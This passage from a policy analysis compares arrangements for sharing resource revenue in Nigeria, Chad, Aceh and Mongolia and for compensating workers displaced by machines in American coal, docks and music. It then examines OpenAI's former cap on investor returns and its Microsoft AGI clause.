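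Oil changed who gained from the rule. Nearly all of it came from the Niger Delta and the sea beyond, and by the mid-1970s it supplied about four fifths of federal revenue, so most of the country stood to gain from cutting the producing areas' share. The constitution could not prevent this, because army officers had seized power in 1966 and ruled by decree. General Yakubu Gowon's government cut the share to 45% in 1970, just after a civil war over the secession of the southeast, and took all offshore revenue for itself the next year. It cut the share again in 1975, to 20%. By the early 1980s the share was down to a few percent, and the elected government of 1979–83 did not restore it.

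Protests in the delta grew in the early 1990s. Campaigners from the Ogoni, one of the delta's smaller peoples, forced Shell to stop producing oil on their land in 1993. Two years later, the military government hanged their leader, the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa. According to *Nigeria's Permanent Constitutional Transition* (2019), a 13% minimum revenue share for producing states first appeared in the last draft constitution of the military era and then became part of the 1999 constitution.

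Nigeria's 1999 constitution lets the National Assembly decide how to divide national revenue, but producing states must receive "not less than thirteen per cent" of the revenue from their natural resources. An amendment needs two thirds of both chambers and 24 of the 36 state assemblies. Thirteen assemblies can therefore block one, so the nine oil-producing states need at least four allies. Nobody has lowered the minimum since 1999.

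### What the 13% applies to

The federal government could not easily change the percentage, so it disputed which oil revenue it applied to, arguing that oil under the sea did not come from any state. In the Supreme Court of Nigeria's *Attorney-General of the Federation v Attorney-General of Abia State & 35 Others* (2002), the state of Akwa Ibom complained that the government was withholding 40% of its share, about ₦15 billion in all. If so, the state was receiving 7.8% instead of 13%.

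The judges held that a coastal state's territory ends at the low-water mark, so offshore oil earned it nothing. The National Assembly then restored much of what the coastal states had lost. A 2004 act let them count oil under water up to 200 meters deep, as a case summary from Legalpedia (2012) explains.

The constitution also counts only revenue that reaches the Federation Account, the pool that the federal and state governments divide. Under the petroleum law of 2021, much of the government's income from production-sharing contracts never reached it. The state oil company kept 30% of the profit oil as a management fee, and another 30% went to exploration in new areas. Only ₦40 of every ₦100 reached the account, so a producing state got ₦5.20 on oil to which the 13% applied. The invented mining company could shrink the valley families' share in much the same way, by paying its parent a fee.

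The law firm Templars (2026) reports that a presidential order ended both deductions. The order took effect in February 2026, according to Arise TV's *NNPC Remits 100% PSC Profits to Federation Account*. The state should now receive ₦13 from the same ₦100. But a later president could withdraw the order, and widening or narrowing the base has never required a constitutional amendment.

### The host-community trusts

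The 13% goes to state governments, and villages beside the wells may receive little of it. Channels TV's *Higher Revenue Allocations To Oil Communities Have Helped Reduce Attacks* (2026) says these communities often demand that governors pass part of it directly to them. The 2021 law created a separate source of money by requiring each oil company to set up a trust for its host communities and pay in 3% of its operating costs from the previous year.

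This base is steadier than profit. A company that spends $200 million a year on operations owes $6 million whether oil sells for $50 or $100 a barrel. The communities therefore gain nothing from a boom, and their payment shrinks if the company becomes more efficient. Costs are also hard for outsiders to check. Opaluwa's review for the Nigerian budget-monitoring group BudgIT, *Five Years of the Host Community Development Trust*, found that communities often could not verify what companies owed them.

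By October 2025 the trusts had received ₦373 billion, according to the oil regulator, NUPRC (2025). One trust in Rivers State had paid for a block of 18 classrooms and rebuilt a 20-bed hospital, but communities elsewhere are still waiting. Arise TV's *PIA* quotes the regulator as saying that there were more than 155 trusts and that more than 79 of them had money. *NUPRC registers 172 trusts, moves to end host community crisis* (Nnamani, 2026) reports that there were 172 trusts by August 2026. Registering a trust costs a company little, so the number of trusts with money is the better measure.

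Opaluwa found that no company had met the law's nine-month deadline for setting up a trust, and that about 30% of license holders still had none after five years. The regulator can fine companies or revoke their licenses, but Opaluwa found no record that it had punished any. In many communities, residents did not know about the first meetings to choose trustees, and former company employees, politicians and traditional leaders came to dominate the boards.

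### Chad and the World Bank

In the late 1990s, an international consortium led by Exxon planned to develop oil fields in southern Chad and build a pipeline to the coast of Cameroon, at a cost of $3.7 billion. The World Bank group lent only $292.9 million, about 8% of the total, according to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*, but companies valued its involvement as protection against the government breaking its terms. *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation* explains the theory that a government would hesitate to do so if it could lose future loans from such lenders.

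The Bank made its support conditional on a law governing how Chad would spend the money. Parliament passed it, and it took effect in January 1999. The oil companies would pay Chad's royalties and dividends into a London bank account monitored by an independent body, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*. Ten percent would go to a fund for future generations. Most of the rest would go to "priority sectors" such as health, schools and roads, with a small share for the producing region. The law did not cover oil companies' income taxes, which later became a large part of the revenue.

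| Out of every $100 in royalties | 1999 law | After the 2006 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations | $10 | $0 |
| Priority sectors | $72 | $65, with security now included |
| Producing region | $4.50 | $5 |
| Government's general use | $13.50 | $30 |

Exports began in October 2003. By late 2005 President Idriss Déby faced an armed rebellion and a budget crisis, and the government wanted the savings. The oil minister told OGN News that the law needed adapting "to the needs of the moment" (*Chad rejects law change objections*). The amendments moved the $36 million already saved for future generations into the general budget (*The Chadian experiment*, Oil & Gas Journal).

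The Bank responded in January 2006 by suspending $124 million in aid and freezing the oil account. The dispute also held up a review of Chad's program with the IMF. According to Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, the government then told the oil consortium to pay the treasury directly or stop production. Chad could make this demand because the oil that would bring in future revenue was still in the ground, whereas the Ok Tedi savings had already left Papua New Guinea and were safe in Singapore.

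In July 2006 the two sides compromised. Chad promised to spend 70% of its budget on programs to reduce poverty, according to the World Bank (2006), but it did not bring back the fund for future generations. In September 2008 it repaid the roughly $66 million it still owed for the pipeline, and the Bank withdrew from the project. High oil prices made the repayment easy, since Chad was earning more than that in a month.

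The Bank's power to refuse was greatest before construction, when the companies would not proceed without the Bank. Afterward, it could only withhold loans from a government that needed them less each year, which is why Gould and Winters called the deal an obsolescing bargain.

Déby's government faced a real emergency when rebels reached the capital in 2006 and again in 2008. Crisis Group credits oil-funded military spending with defeating the rebellion in 2009. Few governments will keep savings abroad under such a threat. A law could let the government borrow a limited part of the fund in a defined emergency, with a repayment schedule, so that it has an alternative to abolishing the fund.

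### Aceh's gas share and autonomy fund

Aceh, at the northern end of Sumatra, fought a separatist war against Indonesia from 1976 to 2005. Resentment over the Arun gas field, whose profits mostly left the province, helped sustain the war. In 2001 the government offered Aceh 70% of its oil and gas revenue for eight years, but the war continued. The peace agreement signed in Helsinki in August 2005 also set the share at 70%, but with no end date, and it covered future discoveries.

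Aceh's percentage share of gas revenue has outlasted Arun's exports of liquefied gas, which ended in 2014. The Acehnese had negotiated a large share of a field that was already running down. If revenue falls from 100 to 5, a 70% share falls from 70 to 3.5 without anybody breaking the agreement.

Aceh came to depend much more on an autonomy fund that was not in the Helsinki agreement. Parliament created the fund in the 2006 law that put the agreement into effect. *Erdi Temui Mendagri Wali Nanggroe bahas masa depan dana otsus Aceh* (2025), from the Aceh office of Indonesia's state auditor (BPK Aceh), gives the formula. Aceh received an amount equal to 2% of the national budget for general grants to local governments from 2008 to 2022. It receives 1% from 2023 to 2027, and then the fund ends.

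This base doesn't depend on gas, so it protected Aceh when the Arun field declined. It also grew with the national budget. The government still cut the money within the formula's 20 years. According to VOI's *Aceh Government Hopes Aceh Special Autonomy Funds Are Not Cut Into Pieces*, it cut about 157 billion rupiah in 2025. That was roughly 3.5% of that year's fund. The news agency Antara reported that the government also reduced Aceh's general transfers for 2026, then agreed to restore about 1.7 trillion rupiah (US$101 million) after severe floods.

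The end date is a bigger danger, because the fund will disappear if lawmakers do nothing. In May 2026 a parliamentary committee approved a bill to revise the 2006 law. Committee member Muslim Ayub wanted to make the fund permanent and set it at 2.5% of the national grants, two and a half times the current rate (DPR RI, *Muslim Ayub Dana Otsus Aceh Harus Berlanjut Tanpa Batas Waktu*, 2026). In August the law minister hoped to finish the revision by the end of the year (Asmaaysi, *Otsus Aceh Berakhir 2027, Pemerintah Kejar Pembahasan Tahun Ini*, 2026). On December 4 the government was still completing the list of issues it would raise with parliament (Pambudi, *Mendagri Pimpin Finalisasi DIM RUU Perubahan UU Pemerintahan Aceh*, 2026).

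Aceh would find it hard to wait. *Desentralisasi Fiskal Asimetris*, an article in parliament's journal, describes the province as still heavily dependent on the fund. But the government also wants something from Aceh. *Indonesia*, an analysis by the consultancy Horizon Engage, notes that officials have expanded Aceh's role in managing offshore oil and gas while trying to revive exploration. New gas would strengthen Aceh's bargaining position and finally produce revenue to which the 70% share would apply.

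### Mongolia's payments before the revenue arrived

Mongolian politicians promised people money from a mine that did not yet exist. In the 2008 election, the Democratic Party offered every citizen 1 million tugriks, and the ruling party responded with an offer of 1.5 million (about $1,300). In October 2009 the government signed an investment agreement for Oyu Tolgoi, a huge copper and gold deposit in the Gobi Desert, and a month later parliament created the Human Development Fund to distribute mining income. The mine did not ship copper until 2013.

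The fund paid each citizen 120,000 tugriks in 2010, then 21,000 a month, about $17, until the middle of 2012. The monthly payments to 2.8 million people cost about 700 billion tugriks a year. Revenue from older mines could not cover this, so the government borrowed and used advances from Oyu Tolgoi's investors and a Chinese coal buyer. Each person received about 500,000 tugriks in total, half of the smaller promise and a third of the larger one.

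Borrowing to pay a dividend early makes the later dividend harder to afford. Suppose a government expects 100 a year from a mine that opens in three years, and until then borrows at 8% to pay citizens 50 at the end of each year. When the mine opens, the government owes 162, and interest alone is 13 a year. If the mine brings in 100 a year, the government can cover both the interest and the 50 dividend. If the mine brings in 60, the government cannot cover both, although it could have paid the dividend without the debt.

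The payments stopped after the June 2012 election. The government had spent the advances, coal prices were falling, and new limits on deficits were about to take effect. The Democrats, who led the next government, switched to an allowance of 20,000 tugriks a month for each child. A new election law had banned parties from promising cash, which kept them from bidding against each other again. In 2016 CGD wrote that Mongolia's dividend had "largely faltered".

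Voters were too divided to protect the payment. A couple with two children saw their monthly payment fall from 84,000 tugriks to 40,000, while adults without children lost theirs entirely. Mongolians had received the payment for less than three years, compared with 34 years for Alaskans before their dividend was first cut, and had never known it as a dependable part of their income. A drafter can avoid this problem by making the first payment due only after the revenue arrives and calculating it from money already received.

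### When each protection failed

| Protection | When it worked | When it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution in Nigeria | 1960–66, and for the 13% minimum since 1999 | After the 1966 coup; since 1999, in disputes over the base |
| World Bank in Chad | Until late 2005 | When the pipeline was running and oil revenue exceeded what the Bank could withhold |
| Peace agreement in Aceh | Since 2005 for the 70% share | Still in force, but it could not replace the gas and did not cover the autonomy fund |
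| Voters in Mongolia | 2010 to mid-2012 | When the advances ran out and a new government favored children |

Nigeria's constitution has worked best, at least since 1999. Like the constitution that protects Alaska's oil savings, it forces lawmakers who want to break the rule to first win a vote that they would probably lose. But this protection lasts only while the government obeys the constitution, as Nigerians learned in 1966. The World Bank did not depend on Chad's courts or politics, but Chad could escape its control by repaying what it owed. A lender is therefore a reasonable guarantor for a payment due before or during construction, but a poor one for a fund meant to help people born decades later.

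### Whether a share needs a threat behind it

A pessimist could read these cases as evidence that governments share resource revenue only with people who can disrupt production. Nigeria's rulers cut the delta's share after the secessionists lost the civil war, and agreed to restore part of it after the Ogoni protests. Indonesia gave Aceh a permanent share only after a long war. Chad's oil-producing south had a rebel movement until 1998 but no comparable force by the time the oil flowed, and it received about 5%.

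Threats better explain why governments made these promises than why they kept them. From 2006 to 2009, armed groups in the Niger Delta blew up pipelines, kidnapped oil workers and cut Nigeria's production sharply. In 2009 the government offered the fighters an amnesty with monthly allowances, rather than a larger share for the producing states, and the attacks declined. The states' share stayed at 13% both during the attacks and after they declined, so the threat of violence cannot easily explain why it lasted. Fear of new attacks may still have discouraged politicians from trying to lower the share, and nothing in the record can rule that out.

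The Acehnese rebels handed over their weapons by the end of 2005, and European and Southeast Asian monitors left a year later. The autonomy fund began after they had left and has followed its schedule, apart from the recent trimming. Memories of the war may have helped keep it on schedule. In August 2026 the security minister appealed for peace in Aceh while the government was discussing the extension, but this does not show that anyone was threatening to fight. Outside these four countries, Norway's municipalities and the Māori tribes with relativity clauses have received their money for years without threatening violence, so a threat is not always necessary. It is more plausible that one is needed where courts are weak and governments change by force.

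Threats also hurt the people who make them. In Chad, rebellion gave the government a reason to move money from savings to the army. Nigeria's 2021 law deducts the cost of repairing sabotage from a community's trust money, so villagers can lose a clinic because of an attack they had no part in. Fighters who can stop the flow of oil may trade that power for personal benefits, as many did in the amnesty, leaving the villages with less to bargain with.

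A group with the power to disrupt should therefore use it to get terms that will still work when the power is gone. Aceh's rebels obtained a permanent percentage of revenue but no guaranteed minimum to make up for falling gas revenue. If they had also obtained a minimum linked to the national budget, renewed automatically unless parliament voted to end it, the province would not need a new law before 2028.

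## Paying workers replaced by machines: coal, docks and recorded music

Land claims are an imperfect guide to compensating people for lost jobs. The valley families can identify the fields they lost, but a worker replaced by a machine usually never owned the job. An employer that halves its workforce also takes jobs from people it would have hired later, and nobody can identify those people. Workers do have one advantage in bargaining, since employers often need their cooperation to bring in the machines. Between 1942 and 1960, three American unions of miners, longshoremen and musicians used their bargaining power to win funds that employers paid for.

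### A royalty on every ton of coal

In 1945 the United Mine Workers asked mine owners to pay 10 cents on every ton of coal toward medical care, according to e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia. The owners refused, and in April 1946 the miners went on strike, 400,000 of them according to E&E News' *A battle victory for coal unions facing an energy war*. President Truman had the government seize the mines, and the interior secretary agreed with the union's president, John L. Lewis, to create a welfare and retirement fund financed by 5 cents a ton.

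By 1952 the royalty had risen to 40 cents. The magazine Southern Exposure describes how the fund's doctors searched the coalfields for injured miners, some of whom had been in bed for years. By the end of 1955, 97,000 disabled miners had received rehabilitation. The fund also built ten hospitals in Appalachia and paid for the care of working miners, pensioners and their families.

In return, the union accepted machines it could have fought. Justice Stephen Breyer recounted this exchange in a 1998 U.S. Supreme Court dissent, citing a federal commission's finding that coal employment fell by 75% between 1950 and 1969.

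Charging the royalty per ton made sense for a union that expected machines to replace miners. Suppose a mine produces 1 million tons a year with 500 miners who each work 2,000 hours, and machines then let 250 miners dig the same amount. A royalty of $1 a ton would still raise $1 million a year, but a royalty of $1 per hour worked would fall from $1 million to $500,000. The fund still lost income, though, when customers bought less coal or bought it from non-union mines.

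Both problems hurt the fund in the late 1950s, when the coal market slumped and the royalty stayed at 40 cents. The agreement fixed only the owners' payments. Trustees could cut benefits to match the fund's income, and nothing guaranteed lifetime health care, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). According to Southern Exposure, the fund cancelled the health cards of 35,000 miners on one day in 1960 because they had been jobless for over a year. Thousands of widows and other family members also lost their coverage, while miners who still had jobs kept theirs.

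Two years later they put the hospitals up for sale. Miners struck in protest without their leaders' support, but a Presbyterian mission board bought the hospitals for $8 million, most of it federal money. Union membership had fallen from 400,000 in 1945 to about 90,000, so the union could no longer threaten the country's coal supply as it had in 1946. Lewis had seen early on that the royalty was also vulnerable because the owners could refuse to renew it when a contract expired.

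The union's leaders did not always serve the miners either. Tony Boyle, who led both the union and the fund in the late 1960s, kept between $14 million and $75 million of the fund's money in accounts that paid no interest, at a bank the union controlled. In 1971, after a lawsuit on behalf of 17,000 miners and widows, a judge ordered new trustees and consistent pension rules. Unions that bargain for such funds should therefore not be able to use the money themselves.

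### When the base shrinks and the claimants multiply

Suppose union mines pay the fund $1 a ton on 100 million tons of coal, and it divides the money equally among 50,000 retired and displaced miners, who get $2,000 each. Union output then falls by 4% a year, and the number of claimants grows by 3% a year as more miners retire or lose their jobs.

| Year | Union coal (million tons) | Claimants | Payment per claimant | Royalty needed to keep paying $2,000 |
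|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50,000 | $2,000 | $1.00 a ton |
| 10 | 66 | 67,200 | $989 | $2.02 a ton |
| 20 | 44 | 90,300 | $489 | $4.09 a ton |

Each payment is 0.96 ÷ 1.03 times the previous one, so it shrinks by about 6.8% a year. After 20 years, the payment is a quarter of its original size, even though every company has paid the full royalty. With inflation of 2% a year, it would buy only a sixth as much as the first payment.

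Raising the royalty to $4.09 a ton also gives companies a strong reason to leave the agreement. If companies producing a fifth of the remaining coal leave, the others must pay $5.11 a ton, which gives them even more reason to leave.

A drafter can keep benefits from depending on later coal sales by requiring the company to fund them when it installs the machine. At 4% interest, about $27,200 held by trustees is enough to pay a miner $2,000 a year for 20 years. This takes far more cash at the start than a royalty does, so a union that insists on it may have to settle for smaller benefits.

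### How Congress kept the miners' benefits going

In 1978, coal companies that signed the national contract agreed to contribute enough to maintain retirees' health benefits for as long as the companies stayed in the coal business. This made leaving the business more attractive. As companies left, the remaining ones also had to pay for the retirees of those that had left.

Congress responded with the Coal Act of 1992, which assigned retirees to companies that had once employed them, including some that had left the coal business long before. One of these, Eastern Enterprises, had stopped mining in 1965 and became responsible for more than 1,000 retired miners. It sued, and in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in its favor.

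The justices disagreed about whether anyone had made a promise. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who voted with the majority, wrote that the miners' expectation of lifetime care came from agreements signed long after Eastern left. Breyer conceded that Eastern had made no contractual promise, but replied that it and other companies had led miners to expect lifetime care in the 1950s, when the companies needed the union to accept machines. He added that Eastern had received about $100 million in dividends from a coal subsidiary between 1966 and 1987. If the early contracts had said how long benefits would last and what a departing company owed, the miners wouldn't have needed to rely on what people had understood 40 years earlier.

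The pension plan had a similar problem on a larger scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefits for United Mine Workers of America Retirees* (2017) reports that in the plan year ending in June 2015, the plan covered 9,218 working miners and paid 90,754 retirees and survivors, nearly ten for each working miner. Employers contributed $97.1 million that year, and the plan paid out $618.5 million. To cover the payments from contributions alone, employers would have had to pay more than six times as much. In ISHN's *Retired miners risk losing health care, pensions*, the union's president complained that bankruptcy courts were letting more and more companies stop contributing.

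Congress secured health benefits for 22,600 miners and family members in 2017, according to the Office of Sen. Joe Manchin's *Timeline of Work for Miners Pensions and Healthcare*. In 2019 Congress also agreed to support the miners' pension plan. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) budgets $725.6 million for the health and pension plans in 2026 and $729.3 million in 2027.

The Heritage Foundation's *Government Intervention in Coal Mining Seven Decades Ago No Justification* argues that taxpayers never owed this money, because the 1946 agreement covered only the period when the government ran the mines. That is a fair reading of the agreement, though the government's role in creating the fund may have encouraged miners to expect its support. The Heritage Foundation's *6 Things Every American Should Know About Congress’ Bailout* makes the stronger objection that rescuing one plan encourages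 other employers and unions to promise more than they set aside. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Bipartisan American Miners Act of 2019* (2019) partly addresses this by stopping the federal payments unless employers keep up their contribution rates, but it does nothing about companies that go bankrupt.

By 2019 the union's power came more from Congress than from strikes. Its retirees were concentrated in a few states, and the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, backed the pension rescue. The pensions went to retired miners and their survivors, but miners who had lost their jobs before earning a pension got nothing from the rescue.

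### The longshoremen's fixed fund

In 1960, longshoremen on the Pacific coast still moved much of the cargo by hand. Their work rules limited how much they lifted at once, set the size of each crew, and sometimes required them to handle the same cargo twice. That October, their union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, gave up most of these protections. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers bring in machines, change methods and stop hiring men they didn't need. Cargo that arrived on pallets could go to the ship without being unpacked.

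The employers agreed to add $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million. These fixed payments protected the fund from a fall in tonnage, but the longshoremen got no share of the savings if machines cut costs by more than the employers expected. If the money ran short, the fund would reduce all benefits in proportion. Employers could also withhold up to $13,650 for each day of a strike that broke the agreement.

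Only fully registered men could claim from the fund. Wikipedia's *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* explains that the fund excluded partially registered "B" men, who got work only when no more fully registered men were available. These men were the most exposed to the machines, since they would be the first to go without work when machines reduced the day's jobs.

Part of the money was meant to guarantee fully registered men a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their hours. The guarantee did not cover hours lost to a fall in trade, but trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the fund had $13 million left in 1966, about 45% of what employers had promised to pay. The union voted to give most of this to men who still had work, paying $1,200 to each of 10,000 full-time longshoremen, and the next agreement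 dropped the guarantee.

The agreement also had strengths. The men who received the bonuses had given up work rules that protected them, and insurance can succeed even if nobody needs to claim. The fund paid for early retirement, which let employers reduce the workforce without dismissing registered men. But the surplus could have helped the B men. A drafter should decide before a fund opens who will get any money left over, because otherwise the current members will probably vote to give it to themselves.

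The 1966 agreement gave employers the right to choose permanent "steady men", who depended less on the union for their next job. Workers' Liberty, a socialist group critical of the union's leaders, reports that members approved this agreement by seven to five, after approving the 1960 one by two to one. In 1971 the union began a strike that closed the Pacific ports for 134 days. The strike showed that longshoremen could still stop trade more than a decade after they had accepted mechanization, though Workers' Liberty calls it a defeat.

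The longshoremen kept this power because cargo still had to pass through a few ports, and the employers still needed people to unload it. As Vernon's obsolescing bargain would suggest, they therefore did better than the miners. The employers' association has continued to bargain over machines. In a letter to the Port of Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) based its case for automation on more recent contracts with the union.

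### A royalty on records

Musicians were unusual among workers replaced by machines because they made the recordings that replaced them. In the 1920s and 1930s, films with recorded sound replaced theater orchestras, and radio stations began playing records instead of hiring bands. Musicians had no legal right to payment when someone played a record. But record companies needed new songs, and in 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records.

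The record companies had stockpiled recordings and tried using musicians in Cuba and Mexico, but their supply was running short by the summer of 1943. Decca agreed to pay a royalty that September. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944, a month after the union's president, James Petrillo, refused President Roosevelt's request to end the strike. The union's fund received 2.5% of gross sales, according to a history by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), but Motion Picture Herald (1944) described a fee per record that started at a quarter of a cent.

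By 1947 the fund had collected $4.5 million, which the union's local branches spent on free public concerts. Congress then banned employers from making most payments to unions. After another strike in 1948, the two sides moved the money to an independent trust, which still exists.

The trust created new work for musicians but did not compensate those who had lost jobs. A violinist dismissed by a theater could play a few concerts in a park, but so could a colleague with a full-time position. According to Variety (1956), the trust paid for more than 23,000 performances in 1955, providing 179,000 individual jobs. The union had about 260,000 members a few years later, according to Time. That is less than one concert a year per member, so the trust can't have replaced many musicians' lost income.

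Musicians who still made recordings thought that even this was too generous. By 1956 the trust also received payments for old films shown on television, and the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that Hollywood musicians wanted part of the money because they had played the music. Petrillo's supporters could answer that it took the whole union to win the royalty. In 1958 the film musicians voted 580 to 484 to leave for a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America. The longshoremen who kept their jobs had voted themselves a bonus. The recording musicians could not do the same because they were a minority in their union, but the film companies needed them, so they could bargain through another union.

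The union later set up separate funds for recording musicians, who also receive newer royalties for satellite radio and some kinds of streaming. *AFM & SAG-AFTRA Fund Distributes Record $91 Million in Royalties* (Griffin, 2023) describes payments from one such fund to session musicians and singers. That year's total was about 20 times what the trust now spends on live music.

The trust's income fell because it depended on sales of formats that people were no longer buying as much. It received more than $20 million a year in the early 1980s, according to The New York Sun's *Concert Fund Dries Up*, but only $3.4 million by the mid-2000s. The Associated Press' *Steep Drop In CD Sales Hurts New York-Based Music Performance Fund* (2011) reported that the trust got a few cents for every CD and nothing for downloads. Trustee Dan Beck wrote that the trust kept its general grants at a minimum of $500,000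 a year by drawing down its reserves to dangerous levels. Around 2017, a new agreement between the union and the companies extended the payments to streaming.

The Music Performance Trust Fund's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) records that the trust spent $4.57 million on grants and helped pay for 4,728 performances in the year to April 2025. After inflation, that spending is at most about 7% of the trust's yearly income in the early 1980s. The record companies are not short of money, with American revenue of $11.5 billion in 2025, according to Sink's *US Recorded Music 2025 Annual Revenue Achieves New High* (2026). The trust's old rate, which The Sun gives as 0.2% of sales, would bring in $23 million if applied to all of that revenue. Anyone drafting a similar promise should base payments on income from recordings "in any form", so that the beneficiaries don't need a new agreement each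 time the technology changes.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

A government can also pay displaced workers from taxes, so that the money doesn't depend on sales in one industry. From 1962 the United States did this through Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) lists the program's main benefits as training, help finding work and income support during training.

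Eligibility for the program depended on why a worker had lost a job. If imports closed a furniture factory, its workers could qualify, but if the factory replaced them with machines, they generally could not. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated the cause. Those who qualified then had to apply for benefits individually. A program for workers displaced by AI would also have to establish why jobs were lost.

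The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) says that Trade Adjustment Assistance had served more than 5 million people since 1974 and certified over 100,000 a year as eligible. But *The China Syndrome* (2013), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, found that in the places Chinese imports damaged most, spending on disability benefits rose far more than spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance. Most of the public money that reached these places came from programs unrelated to trade.

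Researchers disagree about how much the program helped those who used it. An official evaluation by Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) found that participants earned less over four years than similar unemployed workers, partly because they spent time in training. The two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared similar workers whose petitions went to different government investigators, some of whom were more lenient and so more likely to approve help. Hyman estimated that the program raised participants' total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. His comparison is more convincing because workers did not choose their investigator.

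Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) ended because Congress did not renew it. The 2015 law that had renewed the program cut benefits from July 2021 and barred the U.S. Department of Labor from certifying new workers from July 2022. At 100,000 people a year, more than 400,000 who might have qualified have since gone without help. Representative Linda Sánchez wants to restore the program, and her draft *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would repeal the clause that ended it.

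Congress had last renewed the program alongside a law that made it easier for presidents to get trade agreements approved. That law expired in July 2021 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Help for workers had made it easier for some lawmakers to support the agreements. Once they had voted, those lawmakers' opponents had less need to offer anything in return. The agreements remained in force after the program stopped accepting new workers.

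The miners' federal payments appear in the Interior Department's budget as permanent spending, so they continue without a new vote each year. This legal difference helps explain why the miners still receive money and workers who lost their jobs to imports don't, but the miners also had much more power. The retired miners had a union and several determined senators. The workers displaced by imports were scattered across many industries, and those who would lose their jobs after 2022 could not know in time that they needed to defend the program.

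## What AI developers and politicians have promised since 2019

The United States stopped accepting new workers into Trade Adjustment Assistance five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no similar program for people who lose work to AI, and no federal law reserves a share of AI developers' profits or stock for the public. Developers and politicians have instead published proposals, held private talks and made voluntary promises, some of them long enough ago to check whether they were kept.

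### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital and limited how much investors could earn from it, according to The Statesman's *Explained*. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit, whose purpose was to make advanced AI benefit humanity. The caps were an early arrangement similar to the proposed windfall clause, in which an AI developer commits in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits.

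The promise ended on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the caps. The company was still losing money, so it had paid nothing under the promise. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, which must by law pursue a stated mission and consider interests besides its shareholders'. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a 26% stake in the company, worth $130 billion at the time.

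This trade leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, and probably much worse off in the extreme case for which the cap existed. Suppose the investors' caps had added up to $500 billion. If OpenAI produced a total of $400 billion for its owners, the Foundation would have received nothing under the old terms and $104 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9.5 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new ones. OpenAI also gave the Foundation a right to more shares if the stock price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up part of that difference.

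No member of the public had a personal claim on the money above the caps, so protecting it fell to state attorneys general, who supervise charities. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved the restructuring on the condition that the Foundation continue to operate as a genuine nonprofit. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) describes Bonta's conditions as binding and reports that his office has confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition that campaigns for stricter oversight, object that no independent appraiser checked whether 26% was fair value for what the charity gave up. They argue that a court could still order OpenAI to hand over more shares. The Banabans, whose trust no court would enforce, had nobody with such power on their side.

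The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares in the company and still control the board, because a special share of Class N stock lets it choose almost all the directors. That share also gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term that the company's articles do not define. In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing without choosing a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). If the company sells new shares to other investors, the Foundation's percentage stake will normally shrink, but it will still control the board.

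OpenAI said in 2025 that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and to protection against the risks of AI. A translator who loses her job to AI may benefit from a new medicine, as anyone might, but she has no claim on the Foundation for her lost wages.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

In 2019 OpenAI also made an agreement with Microsoft that depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft could sell products based on OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, but its commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI would then be free to use its most powerful systems for its mission. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through seven years of announcements.

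The charter's definition gave no clear way to tell when AGI had arrived. By 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Someone would still have had to judge what a system could earn in the future, because adding up past profits would not be enough. The test also put investors first, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay them in full.

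In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. On February 27, 2026, they stated that the definition of AGI and the verification process had not changed. Two months later they signed new terms. Microsoft's license now runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this wording that the AGI clause no longer had any effect.

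Both companies had good reason to prefer fixed dates to a definition they might later dispute. But the clause was also supposed to serve people outside the contract, who had no say when the companies dropped it. If payments to the public ever depend on a similar trigger, the agreement should let a third party veto changes.

### How companies did on their promises to the White House

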